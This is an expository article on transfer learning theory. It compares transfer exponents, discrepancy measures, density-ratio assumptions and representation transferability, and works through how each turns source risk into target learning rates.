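# Transferability assumptions and fractional-power rates in transfer learning theory

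## What problem does a transferability assumption solve?

In transfer learning, a model trained on one population or task has to work on another. Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* gives the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which was first trained on speakers of American English. It could not understand the speech of over 30 million non-native speakers in the United States, and fixing this took five years or more of collecting new data and retraining. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user, who receives a different mix of email. In both cases, there are many labelled examples from the original users but few from the new ones.

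Transfer learning theory studies what good performance in a source domain guarantees about performance in a target domain. Without further assumptions, good source performance guarantees nothing about the target. A transferability assumption relates the two closely enough for a guarantee to follow.

### Risk, excess risk and noise

An example is an input x with a label y. Most training examples come from the source probability distribution P, but the model is judged by its performance on the target distribution Q. P_X and Q_X are the distributions of the inputs alone. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label. In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk R_P(h) of a model h is its expected loss on a new example from P, which is its error rate under this 0-1 loss.

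The learning method picks h from a fixed model class H, such as all linear classifiers. Often no model in the class is perfect, so most of the theory concerns excess risk:

E_P(h) = R_P(h) − the lowest source risk of any model in H

and likewise E_Q(h) for the target. If the best model in the class errs 10% of the time and h errs 12% of the time, the excess risk of h is 0.02.

Since P is unknown, the standard method is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model in H with the lowest average loss on the n examples. How well this works depends on how flexible H is, usually measured by its VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the models in H can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line, which label everything to the right of a cut-off positive, have VC dimension 1. A threshold can give a single point either label,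 but no threshold can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

It also depends on the noise in the labels. Write g_P for the model in H with the lowest source risk. The noise condition that Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, adopt is

P_X(h ≠ g_P) ≤ c · E_P(h)^β_P for every h in H,

where the left side is the share of source inputs on which h and g_P disagree, c is a constant, and β_P lies between 0 and 1. At β_P = 0 the condition is empty, because a probability never exceeds 1. At β_P = 1 a model with nearly optimal risk has to agree with g_P nearly everywhere. Suppose g_P is the true rule and chance flips 10% of the labels, evenly across inputs. Each input on which h departs from g_P then costs 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in risk, so disagreement is the excess risk divided by 0.8, and β_P = 1. Low values of β_P arise when many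 inputs have labels close to a coin toss, since a model can get those "wrong" almost for free.

The learning rate follows in two steps. When n examples serve to compare h with g_P, the sampling error is roughly the square root of (disagreement × d/n), because only inputs on which the two models disagree can affect the comparison. Putting the noise condition in place of the disagreement gives E_P ≲ √(E_P^β_P · d/n) for the chosen model, and solving for E_P gives

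E_P ≲ (d/n)^(1/(2−β_P)),

up to constants and logarithms. The rate is n^(-1/2) at β_P = 0 and n^(-1) at β_P = 1. With d = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is the difference between an excess risk of about 0.01 and one of about 0.0001.

### Learning in two stages

Many transfer methods reuse a representation, a map φ from inputs to features, and train a small new predictor f, the head, on top of it. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyses this as two rounds of empirical risk minimisation. The first fits one shared φ to several source tasks at once, with a separate head for each. The second holds φ fixed and fits a head to fresh examples of the new task. Once φ is accurate, the number of fresh examples needed grows with the complexity of the heads alone, whereas learning the new task from scratch requires enough examples to learn both the head and the representation.

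The source task need not have human labels. *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the case where the source task is to fill in a masked part of each image or sentence. A typical source loss is then squared error on the missing part, while the target task may be yes-or-no classification with a different loss on different inputs. Excess risk is still defined for both tasks, but it is far from obvious why a small excess risk on the source task should mean a small one on the target task.

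### What can change between source and target

Under covariate shift, the input distributions P_X and Q_X differ, but a given input has the same label probabilities under both. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social platforms where the mix of posts differs, but a given post is about equally likely to express a certain sentiment on either one. It illustrates concept shift, a change in the labelling rule, with newspapers. Two papers' articles can be identical, but which of them count as local news depends on where the paper is. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) observes that much of the research on distribution shift has concentrated on covariate shift.

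Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly use a relaxed condition, which requires the best source model to be optimal on the target as well, E_Q(g_P) = 0. The label probabilities can then change, for instance because target labels are noisier, as long as the best model stays the same. This condition is not strictly weaker than covariate shift, because if no model in H matches the true rule, the best model depends on where the inputs lie, much as a straight line fitted to the left half of a curve differs from one fitted to the right half.

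Under covariate shift, the labeling rule is the same in source and target, but a model with no source error can still do badly on the target. Suppose the inputs are split into two regions, A and B, and H contains the four models that give each region a single label. The true label is positive in both regions, with no noise. All source inputs fall in A, while 60% of target inputs fall in A and 40% in B. The model "A positive, B negative" then has zero source error and a target error of 0.4. The correct model also has zero source error, so no amount of source data can distinguish the two.

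That 0.4 is the floor, the target excess risk that can remain even when source excess risk reaches zero. For a finite model class, the floor is the largest target excess risk among the models that minimise source risk. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026) call this quantity the upper pivot in *Help Me Help You*.

Transfer can succeed even when the source data doesn't cover the target inputs, because the model class matters too. In an example from the earlier Hanneke and Kpotufe paper, source inputs lie on one sphere, target inputs lie on a rescaled copy of it, and H consists of linear separators through the origin. The two sets of inputs never overlap, but each separator classifies an input by its direction alone, so its error is the same on both spheres and transfer is perfect.

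### The older answer: add a divergence

The first general guarantees took the form: target risk is at most source risk plus a measure of how far apart the distributions are. The crudest measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues have two complaints about it. Nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences on sets that have no bearing on any model in the class. They restrict it to the sets on which two models in H disagree. The result, which later papers call the A-discrepancy, is

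disc_A(P, Q) = the largest value of |P_X(h ≠ h′) − Q_X(h ≠ h′)| over pairs h, h′ in H.

(Their own symbol stands for twice this number.) The bound is then

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc_A(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the sum of the source and target risks of the single model u that does best on the two combined. The proof takes three moves. The target risk of h is at most that of u plus the share of target inputs on which h and u disagree. Swapping target inputs for source inputs changes that share by at most disc_A. And the share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their source risks, since wherever two classifiers differ one of them is wrong.

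For a class of finite VC dimension, unlabelled inputs from the source and target are enough to estimate disc_A, and the bound does not assume any particular relation between the two distributions. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the discrepancy to regression and other losses and rearranged the remaining terms. If H contains one model and the labelling rule is the same for source and target, their bound exceeds the true target risk only by the discrepancy, while the older bound exceeds it by the discrepancy plus twice the source risk.

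A change in the labelling rule calls for a different comparison. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, use the Y-discrepancy, which compares the risks themselves:

disc_Y(P, Q) = the largest value of |R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| over h in H.

Estimating it takes target labels, which are the scarce item. It gives E_Q(h) ≤ E_P(h) + 2·disc_Y(P, Q), with the factor 2 because the lowest achievable risks under P and Q can also differ by as much as disc_Y. Combined with the source rate, this becomes

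E_Q ≲ (d/n)^(1/(2−β_P)) + 2·disc_Y(P, Q).

Only the first term shrinks as source data accumulate, because the second does not depend on n. Mohri and Muñoz Medina say that we should not expect such bounds to reach zero as the sample grows, and in their setting they advise discarding older data. If the distribution drifts by at most Δ per step, the bound is smallest when the method keeps only about the latest (d/Δ²)^(1/3) examples, and the guaranteed excess risk stays near (dΔ)^(1/3) however long the history. Researchers are still developing additive bounds. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) again bounds target error by source error plus a measure of shift, now covering both covariate and concept shift and allowing noisy labels.

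In the two-region case the additive bound is tight. There disc_A is 0.4 and λ is zero, so the bound allows a target error of 0.4, which the bad model attains. If 1% of the source inputs are moved into B, the discrepancy falls only to 0.39, so the bound barely changes. But a single labelled example from B now rules out the bad model, and the chance that 500 source examples include none from B is below 1%. A model that is wrong on B now has a source error of 0.01 and a target error of 0.4, so every model in the class satisfies E_Q ≤ 40·E_P. The factor of 40 is large, but a model with zero source error must still have zero target error.

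Another weakness of the discrepancy is that it is symmetric. It is still 0.4 when the two original distributions swap roles, even though a model trained on inputs from both regions has no difficulty when tested on A alone. As Kpotufe points out, transfer is easy when the input distributions are close, but it is not necessarily hard when they are far apart.

### Thresholds on a line

Hanneke and Kpotufe give a cleaner example, with no rare region. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and target inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The true label is positive above 1/2, without noise, and H is the class of thresholds. The model with cut-off t is wrong exactly on the inputs between t and 1/2.

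For t between 0 and 1, the target error is |t − 1/2|. The source spreads its inputs over twice the length, so the source error is half as large. For t above 1 the target error stays at 1/2 while the source error is at least 1/4. Every threshold therefore satisfies

E_Q(h) ≤ 2·E_P(h).

With no noise and VC dimension 1, source excess risk falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and target excess risk falls at the same rate with twice the constant. About half the source examples lie in [0, 1], where they are as useful as target examples, and the rest do not increase target risk.

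The discrepancy is a constant. At t = 1 the target error is 1/2 and the source error is 1/4, a gap of 1/4 that no other threshold exceeds. This gap is the Y-discrepancy here. It is also the A-discrepancy in the version Hanneke and Kpotufe use, which compares each model only with the true one. Ben-David and colleagues' definition compares all pairs of models and gives 1/2, because the thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on all of the target inputs and half of the source inputs. Even with the smaller value, the additive bound is still at least 0.25 with 10,000 source examples, while the true target error is of the order of 0.0002.

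Hanneke and Kpotufe write that the discrepancy would wrongly imply that target error cannot get below 1/4. Strictly, the discrepancy gives only an upper bound, which doesn't guarantee a lower error but doesn't rule one out. Mohri and Muñoz Medina defend their bound as tight because some model in H always has a gap between source and target error arbitrarily close to the full discrepancy. That is true, but here such a model has a cut-off far from 1/2 and a source error of at least 1/4. Empirical risk minimisation can return a cut-off of 1 or more only if no source example falls between 1/2 and 1, and with 30 examples the chance of that is about 1 in 5,600. Among thresholds with source error at most some small ε, the gap between source and target error is also at most ε.

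So once there are source data to learn from, the worst case over the whole class is the wrong one to use. The useful comparison is limited to models with low source excess risk, as that risk goes to zero. A transferability assumption therefore has to specify how fast target error falls as source error falls, which a fixed divergence does not. In the threshold example target error falls in proportion to source error, but in other problems it falls more slowly, as a fractional power determined by the transfer exponent.

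## How is the link between source risk and target risk stated?

In the paper with the threshold example, Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the link between source and target by a single number. They call ρ > 0 a transfer exponent from P to Q if there is a constant C such that

C · E_P(h) ≥ E_Q(h)^ρ for every h in H.

Taking roots turns this into a bound on target excess risk,

E_Q(h) ≤ C′ · E_P(h)^(1/ρ), with C′ = C^(1/ρ),

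which is the form that Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, use for problems with many sources. The power 1/ρ is the transfer power α.

Suppose C′ = 1 and a model has a source excess risk of 0.01. Its target excess risk is then at most 0.01 if ρ = 1, 0.1 if ρ = 2 and about 0.32 if ρ = 4. To halve this bound, source excess risk must fall by a factor of 2, 4 or 16 respectively. Hanneke and Kpotufe express the same relationship in terms of data: n source examples are roughly as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples, so when ρ = 2, 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples.

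If ρ is a transfer exponent for a pair of distributions, so is any larger number, because excess risks in classification are at most 1 and raising ρ only loosens the bound. Hanneke and Kpotufe are interested in the smallest ρ that comes with a small C. The condition on C matters because, with finitely many models and no floor, ρ can be arbitrarily close to zero if C is allowed to grow. In the two-region problem with 1% of the source inputs in B, the transfer exponents include ρ = 1, with E_Q ≤ 40·E_P, ρ = 2, with E_Q ≤ 4·√E_P, and ρ = 1/2, with E_Q ≤ 4,000·E_P². At a source excess risk of 0.01, all three bounds equal 0.4, and the model that is wrong on B attains them. At 0.04, the bound with ρ = 2 gives 0.8, while the other two exceed 1 and so rule nothing out. The exponent describes how the bound behaves as source risk goes to zero, but at a given sample size the constant can matter more.

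If the inequality holds for models with source excess risk below some ε₀, then it holds for every h in H, possibly with a larger constant C. Any other model has a target excess risk of at most 1, which is at most (E_P/ε₀)^(1/ρ), so it satisfies the inequality with constant ε₀^(-1/ρ). Therefore only models that are nearly optimal on the source can raise ρ, though other models can raise C.

### Adding a floor

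The best source model g_P has zero source excess risk, so by the inequality its target excess risk is also zero. The same holds for any model that ties with g_P on the source. A finite ρ therefore implies that source and target share a best model. Hanneke and Kpotufe say that the assumption of a shared best model is easy to remove in exchange for an additive term E_Q(g_P), which they call necessary.

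That cost is ambiguous when several models tie, as in the original two-region problem, where the tied models have target errors of 0 and 0.4. In their 2026 paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe use the worst case:

E_Q(h) ≤ C · E_P(h)^(1/ρ) + floor.

In some classes, models get ever closer to the lowest source risk but none reaches it. To cover these classes, the floor is defined as the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of the largest target excess risk among models whose source excess risk E_P(h) is at most ε.

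A good exponent helps little if the floor is high. In the two-region problem, all four models satisfy E_Q ≤ 0.6·E_P + 0.4, so ρ = 1, but the bound on E_Q is still 0.4 when E_P = 0.

The exponent can also depend on how generous the floor is. Consider a regression with one input x, whose mean square is 1 under both distributions, predictions of the form w·x, and squared loss. Let the best slope w be 0 on the source and 1 on the target. Then E_P = w² and E_Q = (1 − w)². Among slopes with source excess risk at most ε, the worst is −√ε, with a target excess risk of

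(1 + √ε)² = 1 + 2√ε + ε.

The floor is 1, and for small ε the excess over it behaves like √ε, so ρ = 2. But (1 + √ε)² is also at most 2 + 2ε, so doubling the floor gives ρ = 1. An exponent quoted without its floor can therefore be misleading. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a bound with a doubled floor for linear regression in general, 2Λε + 2·E_Q(g_P), where Λ is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the target inputs' mean square to the source inputs'. When source and target share a best model, the bound is Λε.

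### Comparing representations

A transfer exponent applies to a finished model, which has to work on the target as it is. In pretraining, only the representation φ carries over, and the target task gets a new head. Deng and colleagues therefore compare representations, each with the best head available for it. In the notation used here, their condition of representation transferability for two representations φ and φ′ is

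min_f R_Q(f∘φ) − min_f R_Q(f∘φ′) ≤ C · [min_k L_P(k∘φ) − min_k L_P(k∘φ′)]^α.

Here L_P is the pretraining loss, and k is the pretraining head, for example a decoder that reconstructs missing pixels from features. The left side is how much worse φ is than φ′ on the target task, and the bracket is how much worse φ is than φ′ at pretraining. For a fractional α, the bracket must not be negative, so φ′ has to be at least as good as φ at pretraining. In the main theorem, φ′ is the best pretraining representation.

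Refitting the head can greatly reduce target error. Suppose that the target task reverses every label of a noiseless source task. A model with no source error then has a target error of 1 if it keeps its original head. The same representation still allows a target error of 0, because a new head can reverse the labels again, but fitting that head requires labelled target examples.

The two losses can also differ, which is the main reason Deng and colleagues include an exponent. Earlier conditions on representations, such as the task diversity of Tripuraneni and colleagues, are linear. Deng and colleagues argue that a linear condition cannot handle losses of different orders, such as squared error in pretraining and a classification loss afterwards. For two pretraining methods that fill in missing parts of an image, they derive α = 1/2.

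The paper is inconsistent about which risk belongs on the left side of the condition. The displayed definition uses R_Q, the risk on the target task. The next sentence defines a different risk, which does not appear in the display, with inputs from the pretraining distribution and labels from the target task's labelling rule. This second risk is the intended one, because the appendix applies the condition to it when proving the main theorem and when proving that α = 1/2 for the first pretraining method.

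The choice affects what the theorem guarantees. With φ̂ the learned representation and φ* the best pretraining representation, the bound on the target excess risk of the final model is, apart from the error of fitting the head,

C · (pretraining excess risk)^α + 4B · TV + min_f E_Q(f∘φ*).

B is the largest value the target loss can take, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of pretraining and target inputs. Half of the TV term bounds the change in risk from switching from target inputs to pretraining inputs when evaluating φ̂, and the other half bounds the change from switching back when evaluating φ*. If the condition held as displayed, with target risk on the left, neither switch would be needed and the TV term would disappear.

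That term seriously weakens the bound for masked images. Excess risk is at most B, so the bound is vacuous once TV reaches 1/4. If every pretraining input has visibly masked patches and no target input does, TV equals 1, because the set of masked images has probability 1 under the pretraining distribution and 0 under the target distribution. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that masking could increase this discrepancy. The displayed condition would avoid the problem, but their proofs do not establish that it holds with α = 1/2.

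The last term in the bound is the target excess risk that remains with the best pretraining representation and the best head for it, so the bound cannot fall below this value. Deng and colleagues do not bound this term because that would require assumptions about the particular distributions.

### The weak modulus

All of these conditions limit how bad a model can be on the target when it is good on the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the exact limit a name, the weak modulus of transfer:

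δ(ε) = the largest value of E_Q(h) over models h in H with E_P(h) ≤ ε.

The function never decreases, because a larger ε admits more models, and its limit as ε goes to zero is the floor.

In the threshold example, δ(ε) = 2ε up to ε = 1/4, where it reaches 1/2 and stays there. In the two-region problem with 1% of source inputs in B, δ is a step function that is 0 for ε below 0.01, since only the correct model qualifies, and then jumps to 0.4.

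Suppose a condition has the form E_Q(h) ≤ F(E_P(h)) for every h, where F never decreases. Any model with E_P(h) ≤ ε then has E_Q(h) ≤ F(ε), so δ(ε) ≤ F(ε). The weak modulus itself satisfies such a condition, because E_Q(h) ≤ δ(E_P(h)) by definition. It is therefore the lowest curve of this kind, and each transferability assumption amounts to a guess at a simpler curve lying above it:

- The transfer exponent gives δ(ε) ≤ C·ε^(1/ρ) + floor. On logarithmic axes and without a floor, this is a straight line of slope 1/ρ.
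- The Y-discrepancy gives δ(ε) ≤ ε + disc_Y(P, Q) + (lowest source risk − lowest target risk). In the threshold example this is ε + 1/4, which lies above the true 2ε until the two meet at ε = 1/4.
- The A-discrepancy gives the same kind of line, with λ added.

Hanneke and Kpotufe define the modulus δ for one loss shared by source and target, so representation transferability needs a separate modulus. This can be defined as the largest target excess risk, with the best head, of any representation whose pretraining loss is within ε of the lowest. If the displayed condition holds for every φ compared with φ*, this modulus is at most C·ε^α + min_f E_Q(f∘φ*). Under the reading that the proofs use, the bound also includes the 4B·TV term. Hanneke and Kpotufe list mixed losses as an open question, so their results on when such bounds are the best possible do not automatically carry over to pretraining.

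### Bounded density ratios

A much older assumption is that every set of inputs A is at most b times as common in the target as in the source, for some number b, so Q_X(A) ≤ b·P_X(A). If covariate shift also holds and H contains a best possible classifier, this gives ρ = 1.

Let η(x) be the probability that input x has a positive label. A model that disagrees with the best classifier at x errs there more often, by |2η(x) − 1|. Its excess risk is the average of this cost over the inputs where the two disagree. Under covariate shift the cost at each input is the same for source and target, and only the weights on the inputs differ. No target weight exceeds b times the source weight, so

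E_Q(h) ≤ b · E_P(h).

This gives the same constants as before, with b equal to 2 in the threshold example and 40 in the two-region problem with 1% of source inputs in B. The argument fails if the best possible classifier lies outside H, because departing from g_P can then reduce the error on some inputs, and a bounded ratio no longer rules out a floor.

The converse is false, because ρ can equal 1 even when the density ratio has no finite bound b. For linear separators with source and target inputs on two spheres of different sizes, the inputs never overlap, so no finite b exists, but ρ = 1 with C = 1. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider it a significant drawback that the density ratio does not depend on the model class. Small differences in where the inputs lie can make the ratio infinite without affecting any model in H.

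### Why the direction matters

Swapping source and target can change the exponent, as a version of an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe shows. Inputs lie between −1 and 1, labels are noiseless, positive above 0 and negative below it, and H is the class of thresholds. Target inputs are uniform. Source inputs are also uniform below 0, but their density at each t above 0 is t, so they are rare just above 0.

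A cut-off t above 0 has a target error of t/2 and a source error of t²/2. At t = 0.1 that is 0.05 on the target and only 0.005 on the source. A cut-off below 0 has the same error on both. Every threshold then satisfies

E_Q ≤ √(E_P/2),

and no exponent below 2 works, because the ratio between the errors grows without limit as t approaches 0 from above. In the other direction E_P ≤ E_Q for every threshold, so transfer from Q to P has ρ = 1. A model trained on Q sees plenty of examples near the cut-off, and P rarely tests it there. The discrepancy, being symmetric, is 1/8 in both directions.

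The asymmetry matters in practice when there are several tasks. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the best way to combine the datasets can depend on which task is the target, even if all the tasks have the same best model. A single pooled dataset may therefore not be best for every task.

The exponent can also fall below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. This happens when source inputs cluster around the true cut-off, or when source labels are cleaner than target labels, as when controlled laboratory data are used to learn about a noisy real-world setting. If ρ = 1/2, a source excess risk of 0.01 implies a target excess risk of order 0.0001.

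Restricting the discrepancy to models with low source risk still gives a loose bound when the target risk is far below the source risk, because the absolute value |E_P − E_Q| counts gaps in either direction equally. For example, suppose the target excess risk E_Q equals E_P², where E_P is the source excess risk. Among models with E_P at most 0.01, the largest gap is 0.0099. Adding this gap to a source excess risk of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.02, although the target excess risk is at most 0.0001.

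### Two kinds of error

A single exponent is not enough for Neyman-Pearson classification when both classes can change between source and target. In this kind of classification, a heavy-rain detector might have to keep its false alarm rate below a cap τ and, subject to that, miss as little heavy rain as possible. Earlier work let only the rare class, heavy rain, change, so one exponent for the misses was enough. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) lets the common class change too, which means the false alarm rate can be below τ on the source but above it on the target.

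Write F for the false alarm rate and M for the miss rate, both measured with the same smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss, and [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The exponent ρ₁ for misses satisfies

[M_P(h) − M_P(v)]₊ ≥ C₁ · ([M_Q(h) − M_Q(v)]₊)^ρ₁ for every h in H.

The reference model v has the lowest source miss rate among the models that respect the cap in both domains. If several tie, v is the one with the highest target miss rate, the same worst-case choice as in the floor. The exponent ρ₀ for false alarms satisfies

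[F_P(h) − τ_P]₊ ≥ C₀ · ([F_Q(h) − τ]₊)^ρ₀ for every h in H,

where τ_P is the source false alarm rate that guarantees a target rate of at most τ. Kalan and colleagues define τ_P as the smallest such rate, but it has to be the largest. A rate of zero would otherwise usually qualify, and their own check, that τ_P = τ when the common class does not change, would fail.

The false-alarm rate only has to stay under a cap, so the condition on false alarms involves no comparison with a best model. The condition on misses uses the excess miss rate, which is M_Q(v) minus the lowest target miss rate that the cap allows. The two exponents can differ, so a source can be informative about one kind of error but much less so about the other.

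### How the conditions compare

| Condition | What it compares | Where it must hold | Floor | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer exponent, original form | Models | Every model in H | None | Same |
| Transfer exponent with floor | Models | Every model in H | Worst target excess risk as source excess risk goes to zero | Same |
| Representation transferability | Representations, each with its best head | The learned representation and the best pretraining one | Added in the theorem, along with a total variation term | May differ |
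| Neyman-Pearson exponents | Models, separately for each kind of error | Every model in H | For misses only | Same |
| Bounded density ratio | Input distributions | Every set of inputs | None, if H contains the best possible classifier | Same |

In practice, Deng and colleagues' condition is only slightly weaker than the others, even though it involves only two representations. Which representation training returns depends on the sample, so anyone who wants a guarantee in advance has to prove the inequality for every representation it might return. Their proof for the first pretraining method does this in effect, because it uses no special property of the learned encoder. It does assume that some encoder and decoder reconstruct the images perfectly.

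More importantly, the exponents for models apply to a model trained on the source and used unchanged, with no target labels, whereas representation transferability applies to a representation that still needs a head. Some of the final error in the second setting comes from fitting that head to a limited number of target examples. Small values of α in the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

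### Is the weak modulus an empty definition?

One objection to the weak modulus is that its bound on target risk holds by definition. If a method achieves source excess risk ε, its target excess risk is at most δ(ε), whatever the distributions are. Hanneke and Kpotufe themselves call this a tautology. The same objection applies to the transfer exponent, since every pair of distributions has the exponent ρ = ∞, which only bounds target excess risk by a constant.

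The definition becomes informative when δ is bounded for a specific problem. A single model with low source risk and high target risk can refute the claim that δ(ε) ≤ 2ε for a given pair of distributions. Proving the claim requires facts about the problem, such as where the inputs lie or how the covariances compare. The definition also puts older measures on one scale, so they can be compared by which gives the tighter bound for a given problem.

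This reply is convincing for theory, but it doesn't help someone who has a trained model and wants to know whether it will transfer. To calculate δ(ε), they would need the target risk of every model with low source risk, which requires target labels they don't have. Hanneke and Kpotufe say that the strong modulus, a refinement for cases with some target data, is unknown in advance and impractical to estimate.

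The weak modulus may also seem too pessimistic, because it depends on the worst model with low source risk, while a real training method returns a particular one. In the original two-region problem, δ is 0.4 even at very small ε, but a method biased toward giving both regions the same label would return the correct model.

A second problem has the same source data, but the true label in B is negative. The method therefore returns the same model, which now has a target error of 0.4. Even a method that chooses the label of B at random has an expected error of at least 0.2 in one of the two problems. The preference for uniform labels helps only if there is a reason, apart from the source data, to expect B to resemble A.

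## How does a bound on source risk become a rate on the target task?

Once there is a link between source and target risk, turning it into a learning rate takes one substitution. Let N be the number of source examples and n the number of labelled target examples. A learning bound for the source guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model ĥ satisfies

E_P(ĥ) ≤ ε(N).

The link holds for every model in H, so it holds for ĥ:

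E_Q(ĥ) ≤ C · E_P(ĥ)^α + floor.

The right side grows with E_P(ĥ), so putting ε(N) in its place gives

E_Q(ĥ) ≤ C · ε(N)^α + floor.

The guarantee keeps its probability of 1 − δ, because the link involves no sampling. With the source rate for empirical risk minimisation, the result is

E_Q(ĥ) ≲ C · (d/N)^(α/(2−β_P)) + floor.

Hanneke and Kpotufe use this step to prove their upper bound. They first establish the source rate, then apply the definition of ρ. When source and target have different best models, their bound adds the floor E_Q(g_P), with no constant in front.

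Label noise in the source can slow the target rate as much as a poor link does. A clean source (β_P = 1) with ρ = 2 gives a rate of N^(-1/2), and so does a noisy source (β_P = 0) with ρ = 1. The rule that N source examples are worth about N^(1/ρ) target examples therefore holds only when the two noise exponents are equal. In general, Hanneke and Kpotufe put the effective sample size at

N^((2−β_Q)/((2−β_P)ρ)).

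When ρ = 2, a sample of 10,000 source examples is as useful as about 10,000 target examples if the source is clean and the target is noisy, but as useful as about 10 if the source is noisy and the target is clean.

Some learning bounds control the average source excess risk over repeated samples. The conversion still works for α up to 1, because x^α is then concave, and the average of a concave function, such as the square root, is at most the function's value at the average. For α above 1, the conversion can fail. Suppose training fails one time in a hundred, with a source excess risk of 1, and otherwise finds the best model. The average source excess risk is 0.01. With α = 2, the average of the squared risk is also 0.01, which is larger than the square of the average, 0.0001.

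The same conversion applies to any other contribution to source excess risk. If an optimiser always stops 0.0001 above the lowest source risk, then with α = 1/2 and C = 1 the target bound never falls below 0.01, however many examples there are.

### What the power costs in data

If source excess risk falls as N^(-r), the transferred part of the bound falls as N^(-αr). Cutting that part tenfold then takes 10^(1/(αr)) times as much source data.

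| Transfer power α | Source rate 1/N | Source rate N^(-1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/N: 10 times the data | N^(-1/2): 100 times the data |
| 1/2 | N^(-1/2): 100 times | N^(-1/4): 10,000 times |
| 1/4 | N^(-1/4): 10,000 times | N^(-1/8): 100 million times |

With α = 1/2, C = 1 and 10,000 source examples, a source rate of 1/N gives a transferred error of 0.01, and a million examples reduce it to 0.001. A source rate of N^(-1/2) gives a transferred error of 0.1 with 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 million.

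With a floor, extra data helps even less. If the floor is 0.05, increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to a million at the faster rate lowers the whole bound from 0.06 to 0.051.

### A bad exponent or a bad constant?

As source risk falls, a linear link eventually gives a better bound than a square root, but if the constant is large, the source risk may have to be very small first. The bounds E_Q ≤ √E_P and E_Q ≤ K·E_P are equal at E_P = 1/K², and the linear bound is lower only when source risk is below that value.

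With K = 100 the switch comes at a source excess risk of 0.0001, where both bounds allow a target excess risk of 0.01. A source rate of 1/N gets there at N = K², or 10,000 examples. A source rate of N^(-1/2) gets there at N = K⁴, or 100 million. Anyone with less data than that has a better guarantee from the link with the worse exponent. For general links C₁·E_P^α and K·E_P, with α < 1 and a source rate of N^(-r), the exponent becomes the bigger problem once N exceeds

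(K/C₁)^(1/((1−α)r)).

Both kinds of behaviour can occur in a single problem. In the earlier threshold example, source inputs have density t at each point t above the true cut-off at 0, and target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. If we add 0.005 to the source density everywhere above 0, and lower it slightly below 0 so that the total stays at 1, a cut-off t above 0 has a target error of t/2 and a source error of t²/2 + 0.005t. Target error is never more than 100 times source error, so ρ = 1. But for cut-offs well above 0.01, the t² term dominates and the problem behaves as if ρ were 2.

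Suppose training reduces source error to 1/N. The largest target error consistent with that is about 0.068 at N = 100 and 0.005 at N = 10,000. This is a drop by a factor of 14, compared with 10 if target error scaled as the square root of source error. Between a million and 100 million examples, the same hundredfold increase in data cuts the largest target error by a factor of 98, close to the factor of 100 that a linear relationship would give. Someone who plotted only the first range would conclude that the exponent was close to 2.

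### Pretraining, then fitting a head

When only a representation carries over, the substitution is the same but other errors come in alongside it. In Deng and colleagues' setting, N unlabelled examples determine a learned representation φ̂, and empirical risk minimisation on n labelled target examples then fits a head f̂ with φ̂ held fixed. Let φ* again be the best pretraining representation. The target excess risk of the final model is exactly the sum of three gaps:

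- R_Q(f̂∘φ̂) − min_f R_Q(f∘φ̂), the cost of having to fit the head from n examples;
- min_f R_Q(f∘φ̂) − min_f R_Q(f∘φ*), the cost of having φ̂ in place of φ*;
- min_f R_Q(f∘φ*) − min_{f,φ} R_Q(f∘φ), the cost of using the best pretraining representation when another might suit the target better.

The head-fitting gap comes from an ordinary learning problem with a small model class. Theorem 1 of Deng and colleagues bounds it through the Rademacher complexity of the heads, which measures how well heads on top of φ̂ can match random labels on the n target inputs. The bound also includes a term of order B·√(log(1/δ)/n), where B is the largest value of the target loss. For linear heads with weights of length at most W, the Rademacher complexity is at most W·s/√n, where s is the root-mean-square length of the feature vectors. The gap therefore depends on φ̂ even though it shrinks only with n. A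 representation with very long feature vectors can require more target examples to fit the head, and Deng and colleagues propose a pretraining regulariser that targets the Rademacher term.

The transferability condition bounds the gap between φ̂ and φ*, but applying it requires the two switches between target and pretraining inputs. The condition uses the excess risk of the best decoder for φ̂. The trained decoder's excess risk is at least as large, so the upper bound still holds when it replaces the best decoder's.

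Theorem 1 allows 2B·TV for each switch, where TV is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This is more than necessary for a loss between 0 and B, because its averages under the two distributions differ by at most B·TV. A total of 2B·TV would cover both switches.

The remaining gap is the floor, and it goes into the bound unchanged. With ε(N) as the bound on pretraining excess risk, the result is

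E_Q(f̂∘φ̂) ≤ C·ε(N)^α + head(n) + 4B·TV + min_f E_Q(f∘φ*).

| Term | What it depends on | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred pretraining error | Pretraining loss, complexity of encoder and decoder, C and α | More pretraining data |
| Fitting the head | Complexity of the heads on the learned features | More target labels |
| Shift in inputs | Pretraining and target input distributions | A pretraining population closer to the target's |
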